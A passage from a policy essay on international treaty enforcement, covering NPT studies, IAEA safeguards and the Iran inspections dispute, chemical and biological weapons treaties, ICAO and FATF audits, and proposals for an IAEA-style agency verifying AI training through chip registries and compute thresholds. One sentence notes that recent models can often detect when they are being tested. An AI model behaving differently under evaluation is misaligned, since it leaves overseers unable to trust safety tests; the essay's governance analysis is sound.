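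Downs and colleagues therefore looked at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. They illustrated how depth relates to punishment with two countries that each start with a 100% tariff. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if the punishment for cheating is two periods without the agreement. If the countries value the next period's gains at 95% of the current period's, even the threat to abandon the agreement for good can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat on deeper cuts is too strong.

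Their historical cases mostly fit their argument. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no strong enforcement, and it allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had an excellent compliance record, but most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. They cite Scott Barrett's view that the protocol may have achieved little beyond what countries would have done anyway, though he later recommended its trade restrictions as a model. When trade rules became more demanding, governments strengthened enforcement too. GATT members authorised retaliation only once, but under the WTO it became automatic unless every member objected or the offender backed down.

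The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much deeper cooperation, and its members cheated in ways that are difficult to attribute to vague wording. The treaty let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but both ended up closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%.

The nuclear treaties at the end of the cold war are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. One eliminated a class of missiles and another cut strategic warheads by 40%, without provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the earlier arms build-up is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. That is reasonable for the later agreements but less convincing for the missile treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987,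 four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. They also concede that their argument loses its force if most important problems are coordination problems, like choosing a common format for incident reports.

### Estimating the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have tried hardest to correct for selection in the case of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA. On the surface its record is superb. In the treaty's first 50 years only North Korea withdrew, and no country succeeded in building nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

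A treaty that had no effect could have a similar record. Suppose 80 countries that don't want nuclear weapons join a treaty banning them, while 20 stay out and ten of those build a bomb. None of the members and half of the non-members would then have the bomb, even though the treaty had not changed any country's plans.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Each observation in their data was one country in one year. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, given its circumstances, and used this and other variables to match members with similar non-members. They then ran a regression on the matched cases and estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. Membership also made a country less likely to acquire the weapons.

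By that estimate, members were almost six times less likely to pursue the bomb. But the result depends on whether the matched countries were really alike, which is hard to check because governments that want nuclear weapons have reason to hide it. The estimate overstates the treaty's effect if the non-members had stronger hidden ambitions than the members matched with them, and could understate it if some members joined as cover for a secret programme. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

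Of 13 earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu collected, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* treats their 2016 estimate as the most credible so far but argues that the question may have no statistical answer, because nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random or rerun history without it. Results can also change when researchers reclassify a handful of events, because so few countries have built nuclear weapons and those that did kept their programmes secret. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan had warned of this in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009).

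The NPT could be useful even if it only revealed countries' intentions without changing them. When a government accepts inspections it could have refused, its neighbours learn something about its intentions, and they learn more if it also joins several related agreements. They may then feel less need for weapons of their own. Comparing members with non-members would miss this benefit because both groups receive it.

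### Organisations that continue without achieving much

An international organisation can have a signed treaty and a headquarters and still be inactive. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation in North Africa founded in 1988, met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years. Researchers who count organisations would usually have recorded it as existing throughout. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined how active 70 international economic organisations were between 1948 and 2013. All had at least three members and a secretariat or headquarters, and all aimed at free trade among their members.

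Gray first looked for signs of activity in the Yearbook of International Organizations. She then compared actual trade between pairs of countries with the trade predicted by a gravity model, which uses the size of the two economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language.

| Category | Coding rule for a given year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Active, and members trade at least as much as the model predicts | About 52% |
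| Zombie | Active, but members trade less than the model predicts | Nearly 38% |
| Dead | Missing from the Yearbook or listed as inactive | About 10% |

The line between living organisations and zombies is rough. A war or a bad port can reduce trade, and some pairs of countries will always trade less than a regression of this kind predicts, however well their organisations work. The rule also does not count success in other fields. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade, but it developed what many observers consider the most effective peacekeeping machinery in Africa.

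Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract good staff and if their officials were free to make policy. Location affected recruitment. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous, but struggled to fill senior posts as crime rose and the economy declined. An international AI agency would also have to compete for staff with the companies it oversaw.

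Over a longer period, more organisations disappear than Gray's 10% may suggest. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* covers 1815 to 2015, and 218 of its 561 organisations, or 39%, had ceased to exist. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's death, but that the remaining members may respond with reforms when a dominant regional power leaves.

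In a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray replaced the three categories with four: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. The new method compares an organisation's meetings and other activities with its own past, which helps to distinguish a temporary lull from a lasting decline. It is also easier to apply outside trade, where no model predicts what members should achieve. But because meetings are a measure of output, an organisation that holds many of them could appear healthy while having little effect. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, published after talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, reports Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater's complaint about environmental treaties that produce many meetings and decisions with very little effect on the world.

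### How far the numbers apply to AI

No comparable study of AI treaties is possible yet, because there are too few and they have little in common. Any statistical forecast has to rely on treaties from another field, and the choice of field largely determines the result. If a limit on AI training counts as a security agreement, the average effect in Hoffman's review is close to zero. Trager's proposal to restrict trade with countries that lack a certified AI regulator looks more like a trade agreement, and those have a much better record. This is a weak argument for tying AI rules to market access, because trade treaties may succeed only when governments and exporters both want more trade, and they don't both want a limit on training.

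Most of the evidence also concerns states' promises about things they control, such as tariffs and weapons, whereas frontier AI belongs mainly to companies. Child labour may be a closer parallel, because private employers and families decide whether children work, and a government that signs a treaty then has to change their behaviour. The Convention on the Rights of the Child has almost universal membership but had the worst results of any treaty in the review.

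Another problem is that AI governance can change faster than these studies can track. The organisations Gray studied lasted 19 years on average, and the studies of the NPT use decades of data. Anthropic launched Fable 5, withdrew it on government orders and restored it within about a month. Data with one observation per country per year would barely capture such an episode.

Fast growth changes what counts as a demanding treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough ways to judge a treaty's depth: comparing its limits with the situation on the day of signing, or with the trend before it. The two give similar answers for a slow-moving problem. If governments froze the computing power for training AI models at its current level, the treaty would look shallow on the day of signing, because no company would have to cut anything. Measured against the trend, it would become deeper every month,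 and the temptation to break it would grow. Good compliance in the first year would therefore be weak evidence of good compliance in the third.

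## Inspection bodies: the IAEA and the chemical and biological weapons treaties

Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that the NPT makes countries less likely, on average, to seek nuclear weapons. The IAEA in Vienna is responsible for catching members that cheat. Its safeguards use accounts, inspections and analysis to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and people who call for international AI inspectors usually have this system in mind.

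### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's Statute, which took effect in 1957, required the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy while making sure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, extended IAEA inspections to all the nuclear material of members without nuclear weapons. Those members promised not to acquire such weapons. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

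Under a standard agreement, a government first sends the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility and a list of all its nuclear material. It then reports what enters and leaves each facility. About once a year, the operator stops to measure everything on site, and inspectors check the result against the facility's records. They count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples. They also leave seals and cameras behind so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. Analysts in Vienna then compare the government's reports with the inspectors' data and with outside information such as trade records and news. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) attributes much of the system's reliability to this cross-checking.

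The agency needs to know how much missing material would matter and how quickly it must detect the loss. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for production losses. A timeliness goal is the time within which inspectors aim to detect the loss of that amount, and it depends on how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon.

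| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

All these checks concern material that a government has declared. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997, helps inspectors look for undeclared material. Countries that accept it also report on uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more kinds of site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for particles that reveal past work with uranium or plutonium. With the protocol in force, the IAEA may eventually reach a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, including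 any the country might have hidden. For 2025, the agency reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the EU's statement to the Board.

If inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to the 35-country Board. The Board can find the country in non-compliance, call on it to correct the breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the five countries the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, can veto those sanctions.

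The IAEA is small for the work it does. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which goes to safeguards. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in May 2026. By the IAEA's count, inspectors carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 sites in 2024. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that they spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023.

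### What the accounts can miss

Even an honest plant cannot account for everything. Accountants compute the missing amount as

**opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock,**

and each of the four terms has a measurement error. The problem is worst at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. Suppose one handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%. The books may then be out by 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities, although nobody has taken anything.

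If the 80 kg is one standard error, inspectors relying on the accounts alone could not reliably detect a theft until it reached about 3.3 standard errors, or 263 kg, which is enough for more than 30 bombs. This assumes they want a 95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false alarm in only 5% of years when nothing is taken.

Closing the books every month helps, because a 1% error on a month's throughput of 667 kg is 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. But if an instrument always errs in the same direction, the twelve monthly errors still add up to 80 kg, and someone who took a little every month could pass off the losses as measurement error. Because the accounts establish only roughly where the material should be, plants of this kind also need cameras, seals and inspectors who are there almost all the time to make it hard to move any of it unseen.

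### South Africa, Iraq and North Korea

The IAEA has done its best work with governments that wanted it to succeed. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993. Inspectors checked years of operating records from the enrichment plant against the uranium that remained, and visited any site they asked to see. They found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete, but because the records were old and the plant imprecise, they could not be certain of the exact amount.

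Iraq was the worst failure. It had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been working on a bomb for years, partly in other buildings on the same site. The declared material was mostly where Iraq said it was, but the inspectors' agreement with Iraq gave them little means of looking elsewhere. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to this.

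The IAEA found within months that North Korea had made a false declaration about its plutonium, but other governments failed to stop it from testing a bomb more than a decade later. North Korea signed a safeguards agreement in 1992 and said it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium only once. Samples showed it had done so more than once. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in April the Board reported it to the Security Council, which did little beyond urging it to comply. A deal with the United States froze the programme under IAEA monitoring from 1994. After that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

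### Iran up to November 2026

The Iranian case is still open. Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002, and in 2006 the Board reported the country to the Security Council, which imposed several rounds of sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and closer inspection in exchange for the suspension of sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits.

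On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, after Iran had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2026). Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law, complaining that it had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

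The IAEA had put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, and is a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors should check such material every month. In a letter of 30 July 2025, the IAEA (2025) told Iran that a check was overdue. By November 2026, the agency still had not verified the stock. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the only facility it had inspected since the 2025 strikes was the Bushehr power plant. The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant near Isfahan that Iran had declared just before the strikes began.

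A second war, which began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, disrupted attempts to restart inspections. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said inspections would go ahead, as reported in Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They did not resume at the bombed sites. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. In a statement published by the UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four governments behind the resolution argued that the Statute had required this since the finding of June 2025, and that the Board had delayed to give Iran more time.

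The referral had little force because Russia and China voted against it and can veto any Council action. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with 2006, when the Council followed the Board's report with binding demands and then sanctions. Those sanctions were already back in force by the time of the new referral. Under the 2015 deal, once a party complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them. European governments used this provision in 2025, but restoring the sanctions did not bring the inspectors back either.

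At the Board's meeting on 19 November 2026, the same four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack Iranian nuclear facilities again. It had also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and asked the IAEA to keep what the agency knew confidential.

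Iran has obvious reasons to exaggerate this problem, but it is real, because the list of sites that inspectors need could also help an air force choose targets. Some strategists cited in the review by Hatz want rival powers to deter each other by threatening to disable AI infrastructure. A government that took such a threat seriously would hesitate to tell an inspectorate where its largest data centres were and what they were used for.

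*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) tries to score whole systems of governance by applying six questions from political theory to the IAEA and to five arrangements for governing AI.

| Dimension and question | Rating of the IAEA | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can it justify its decisions to those they bind? | Adequate | States consent by treaty, but enforcement is uneven |
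| Accountability: can it observe conduct, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Strong | Physical measurements, a Board that reviews them, possible sanctions |
| Corrigibility: can it correct or stop a violation? | Strained | Members may leave at 90 days' notice, and vetoes block action |
| Non-domination: can those affected contest its decisions? | Strained | Five nuclear powers control enforcement |
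| Subsidiarity: does authority sit at the lowest workable level? | Strong | National regulators keep control of plant safety |
| Resilience: does it bend under stress without breaking? | Adequate | Its methods improved after Iraq, and it survived North Korea's exit |

The ratings are one person's judgement, as Rost stresses. The "strong" rating for accountability is difficult to accept after 2025. Inspectors can measure uranium very precisely, but only where a government lets them in. In Iran, the IAEA went from knowing the size of the uranium stock to the nearest 100 grams to being unable to confirm where it was.

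### Chemical weapons and biological weapons

The chemical and biological weapons treaties each ban a whole class of weapon, but only the chemical weapons treaty has an inspectorate. They are therefore the nearest thing to a comparison of treaties with and without inspectors.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Permanent body | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague | A support unit with a handful of staff |
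| Routine inspections | Military sites and private chemical plants | None |
| Response to a breach | Members can suspend a country's rights by a two-thirds vote, and can refer it to the UN | Members can complain to the Security Council |
| Best-known breach | Syria, after it joined in 2013 | The Soviet Union, from the start until about 1992 |

The OPCW's inspectors watched member states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, ending in July 2023 when the United States finished destroying its own. They also make around 240 routine visits a year to industrial sites, most of them privately owned. A member may demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory at short notice, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because each feared being inspected in return or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

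Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It had not declared everything, and sarin attacks followed in 2017. That November, Russia used its veto to end a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into who was responsible. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify those responsible itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a weak punishment for using nerve gas but one that no single government could block.

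The Biological Weapons Convention relies on promises and on annual reports that many members don't send. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, enlarged a secret weapons programme soon after signing, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Members began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of pharmaceutical companies and defensive research.

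The OPCW's inspectors deserve only part of the credit for its better record. Many armies had come to regard chemical weapons as a nuisance and were content to be rid of them. Chemical weapons are also easier to track than biological ones. Making them on a militarily useful scale takes tonnes of ingredients, which inspectors can trace, whereas a biologist can grow a large culture of bacteria from a few cells. Because even a tiny quantity of pathogen matters, material accounts like those kept at a plutonium plant would be nearly useless.

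AI has something in common with each. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of equipment, but anyone who has the trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can copy them without anything going missing from anyone's stock.

### The case for an IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The agency they proposed would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, order audits and restrict how developers released their systems. A month later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create one. Neither Guterres nor Altman and his colleagues explained in detail how such an agency would work.

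Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for frontier models, monitor whether countries and companies met them, and spread access to the technology. It would grow in steps, starting with national AI safety institutes testing models and sharing their methods. Governments would then agree on risk thresholds. Next, the agency would compare what companies published with what independent testers found and try out remote monitoring, before starting visits to data centres.

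The agency would inspect companies and facilities directly, whereas the international body proposed by Trager and colleagues would certify each country's regulator. Belfield also adds an incentive, a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would serve the same function as the NPT. Countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. Frontier models can't be built without these chips, so refusing inspection would put a country at a disadvantage. In the earlier game, this would lower the payoff from cheating, provided that the cheater can't make the chips at home or smuggle them.

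The last part of the plan, which fits poorly with the rest, is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at a few secure sites. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than a race between corporations, but China might see it as another Baruch Plan.

### Objections and replies

Critics often start by pointing out that uranium is physical and software isn't. Belfield answers that training is physical enough, because the largest runs need hugely expensive buildings, about as much power as a city and chips from a very concentrated supply chain. Many steps in that chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. Hatz reviews two studies that reach different conclusions. Baker concludes that verifying AI could become no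 harder than problems nuclear arms control has already handled, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in time. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on hardware, but point out that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear equivalent.

Rost makes a related point that the hardware reply doesn't address. An inspector can measure uranium without being able to build a bomb, but judging whether a model is dangerous may require abilities close to the model's own. Tests can show that a model has some capability but can't prove that it lacks one, particularly as recent models can often detect when they are being tested. An agency could therefore count chips accurately and still know little about the models trained on them. Hardware inspection looks promising for enforcing a limit on training, but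 much less so for certifying that a model is safe.

Another complaint is that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is. Experts still argue about how it might cause a catastrophe, whereas after Hiroshima nobody doubted what a nuclear weapon could do. Belfield replies that major governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will produce the missing evidence. The second point seems too hopeful, because in the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Nuclear history also suggests that agreeing on the facts isn't enough. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and each saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no comparable deal on AI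 until the leading powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

The easiest objection to answer is that a treaty binds only states, and private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. The IAEA already inspects commercially owned nuclear plants, and most of the OPCW's industrial visits are to private firms. In both systems, national law requires the companies to admit inspectors. Belfield expects that frontier rules would apply to only five to ten companies. Trade secrets are a harder problem, as the failure of the biological weapons talks showed. A chemical plant's managers can cover a control panel or agree in advance which rooms an inspector enters, but an AI developer's most valuable secret may be the training method that the inspector wants to see.

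Speed is a more serious difficulty. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, the NPT took effect 13 years after that, and the Additional Protocol came in 1997, more than half a century after the first bomb. Belfield finds this slow growth encouraging because it shows that a modest inspectorate can acquire stronger powers. But the IAEA gained many of them only after Iraq had exposed the gaps, and that failure was tolerable because Iraq needed years to build a bomb. In a manuscript dated September 2024, Belfield says that building these institutions may take years or decades. Belfield also assumes that growth in computing power will continue to drive progress, and concedes that the plans make much less sense if better algorithms or training spread over many small sites break that link.

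Hatz describes work by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb made governments consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. If an AI disaster or near-disaster had a similar effect, it would help to have plans and tested methods ready. That is a reason to research verification now, even for someone who thinks no government would currently agree to be inspected.

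The hardest objection to answer is that powerful states exempt themselves. The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and accept inspections only where they choose. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and also have nuclear weapons. Defenders of the NPT reply that an unequal treaty can still make everyone safer, and that more than 180 countries accepted it. This defence mostly fails for AI, because the NPT was meant to stop a technology from spreading beyond the countries that had it. The most powerful AI systems are in the United States and China, so an agency that exempted those two would not inspect the countries whose race it was supposed to restrain.

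The arms treaties between the superpowers may be a better precedent. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. Neither side was exempt, and no international agency took part. According to Hatz's review, Hickey concludes from this treaty that inspectors need to be able to distinguish what an agreement forbids from what it permits. A banned missile can be recognised by its shape and length, but a data centre training a forbidden model may look just like one answering customers' questions.

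Belfield also considers the charge that the IAEA has failed, and answers that most assessments find it remarkably successful at setting standards and detecting non-compliance. He wrote this before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, but they don't really refute it, because the IAEA's inspectors had detected Iran's breaches. The agency has never had a way to force a determined government to comply, and no proposal for AI includes one that doesn't depend on the major powers agreeing.

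Most of the scholars in Hatz's review would combine parts of several institutions, or start with physical inputs and leave the more ambitious functions for later, rather than copy the IAEA. The most optimistic group studies the narrower question of what national regulators can learn from nuclear plant licensing, which requires developers to show in advance that risks will stay below a set level.

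### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between plants that handle loose material, such as dissolved plutonium, and places where the material comes in separate items, such as sealed fuel rods. Separate items, which include AI chips, are far easier to account for because inspectors can count them. If each chip had a unique number in a registry, as Belfield proposes, random audits could check that it was where its owner said it was, without the 1% measurement error of the plutonium plant.

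It is hard to decide how many missing chips would matter. Governments have commonly set the threshold for extra scrutiny at training runs of about 10²⁶ operations. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. So 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in roughly 290 days, and 100,000 in about 29. A significant quantity of chips would therefore depend on the time between inspections. Inspectors who checked every month could tolerate losing track of some tens of thousands of H100s, but if they checked once a year, even 10,000 would be too many.

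These figures are much less reliable than the 8 kg figure for plutonium. Physics sets how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the amount has hardly changed. The corresponding amount of computing is unknown, and it falls as chips and training methods improve. A fixed threshold would therefore gradually stop covering the systems it was meant for.

Counting chips also does not reveal how they are being used. Large data centres need conspicuous power supplies and cooling, so hiding one would be difficult, though perhaps no harder than hiding Iraq's workshops was. At a declared data centre, a monitor would need to know whether thousands of chips were being used together for a single training run. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends coded challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with work its owner has not reported. The auditor learns nothing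 about the content of the chips' work. Inspectors would still have to visit occasionally to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. They would also need to detect violations quickly. A frontier training run takes months and the resulting model can be copied the day it ends, so finding out a year later would be too late to prevent copying.

Krawec matched 24 of the IAEA's methods with possible equivalents for AI. Three of them illustrate how feasibility depends on consent. A public database of AI news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments rates high on feasibility, since independent researchers could start one without permission. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and its analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day maintaining it. Voluntary reports by developers on incidents, outside audits and computing use rate in the middle. Confidential inventories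 of all the hardware in a data centre, which are the equivalent of the lists that nuclear accounting depends on, rate low because they need an authority that can demand them.

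## Bodies that set standards and audit countries: aviation and finance

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards and examines how well countries apply them. So do the bodies behind most international rules on money laundering and bank capital. ICAO cannot ground an unsafe airliner, and the other two cannot fine a bank. If a country does badly, the consequences come from outside these organisations, for example when the United States restricts the country's airlines or foreign banks grow suspicious of customers from there.

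### Aviation audits and access to the American market

ICAO has set more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices for its 193 member countries, on everything from pilots' licences to runway markings. A country that can't or won't meet a standard may opt out by telling ICAO how its own rules differ. This right to "file differences" makes strict standards easier to adopt, because no government has to block one it can't meet. But governments often don't report their differences, and then the system works badly.

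The same treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, requires members to recognise each other's aircraft certificates and licences if the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards. Every government therefore has a reason to care whether foreign regulators are competent.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited countries' oversight of aviation safety since 1999. Auditors work through several hundred questions, such as whether the regulator has enough qualified inspectors and whether it can suspend an airline's licence. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The world average has been a little under 70% in recent years. Because every question counts equally, a high score can hide a dangerous gap, so ICAO separately flags any "significant safety concern".

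The United States adds a penalty. Since 1992 its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed for itself whether other countries' regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator fails, airlines from that country cannot add flights to the United States, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. These restrictions apply even to well-run airlines, which gives them a reason to lobby for a better regulator at home. Mexico failed in May 2021, just as air travel was recovering from the pandemic, and regained its rating in September 2023 after reforming its regulator and aviation law. Thailand took much longer. ICAO flagged it in June 2015 and the FAA downgraded it that December. ICAO removed its flag in 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until 2025.

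Flying became much safer over these decades, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so the trend doesn't show how much the audits achieved. The penalty works only if a country wants something that others can withhold. In June 2022 ICAO flagged Russia, which had kept hundreds of leased foreign aircraft after invading Ukraine and put them on its own register. Russian airlines had already lost access to American and European airspace, and they kept flying at home.

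A regulator that relies on another country's certificate saves work but also accepts that country's mistakes. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, and other regulators largely accepted its judgement. The plane had a flight-control system that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and this system contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the plane while the FAA was still defending it. ICAO's audits were unlikely to catch the fault because they examine whether a country has a working certification system, not whether it judged a particular aircraft correctly. European regulators reviewed the design themselves before they let the plane fly again.

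### How the Financial Action Task Force evaluates countries

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. It has about 40 members and no founding treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its 40 recommendations. Most made that promise through regional bodies that had no part in writing the recommendations.

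Countries evaluate each other. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes a team of about five legal, financial and police experts who spend around ten working days in the country under review. At least 27 weeks later, the full membership discusses the team's report and decides its final wording. A country with serious failings that agrees to fix them may go on the "grey list", which the FATF updates three times a year. The "black list" is for countries that don't cooperate. Iran and North Korea were the only countries on it in 2021, and Myanmar was added in 2022.

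The FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against countries on its black list. Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but it is the best-known example of market enforcement. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that banks penalize listed countries themselves. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for handling dirty money, so banks have to give risky customers extra scrutiny, and they use the list to judge which countries are risky. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and the country's own banks then press the government to change the law.

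### Did listing change the law?

Many countries strengthened their laws against financing terrorism. In a talk about a later book on the FATF, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009 and more than 100 had them about six years later. The current listing process began in 2010. Listed countries were eight times more likely than others to adopt such a law. Almost all of them had one within five years of being listed, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries over the same length of time.

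Selection effects don't easily explain this, because in 2009 none of the listed countries had a strong law, while about 20% of the never-listed countries did. But a country usually had to pass the law to get off the list, and some governments may have done so mainly to end the embarrassment of being on it. The speed of reform therefore shows that listing influenced legislatures, but not that banks were the reason.

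Morse found that countries that depended heavily on cross-border banking reformed fastest. Morse also found that foreign bank lending in the Philippines barely reacted to the FATF's first listing but fell sharply when the FATF threatened a harsher one. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad lobbied for the new law.

### Did listing keep money out?

If market enforcement works as described, less money should flow into listed countries. Morse's 2019 study found that cross-border bank lending to them fell by around 15%. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, also estimated the effect of listing, using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been on the grey list.

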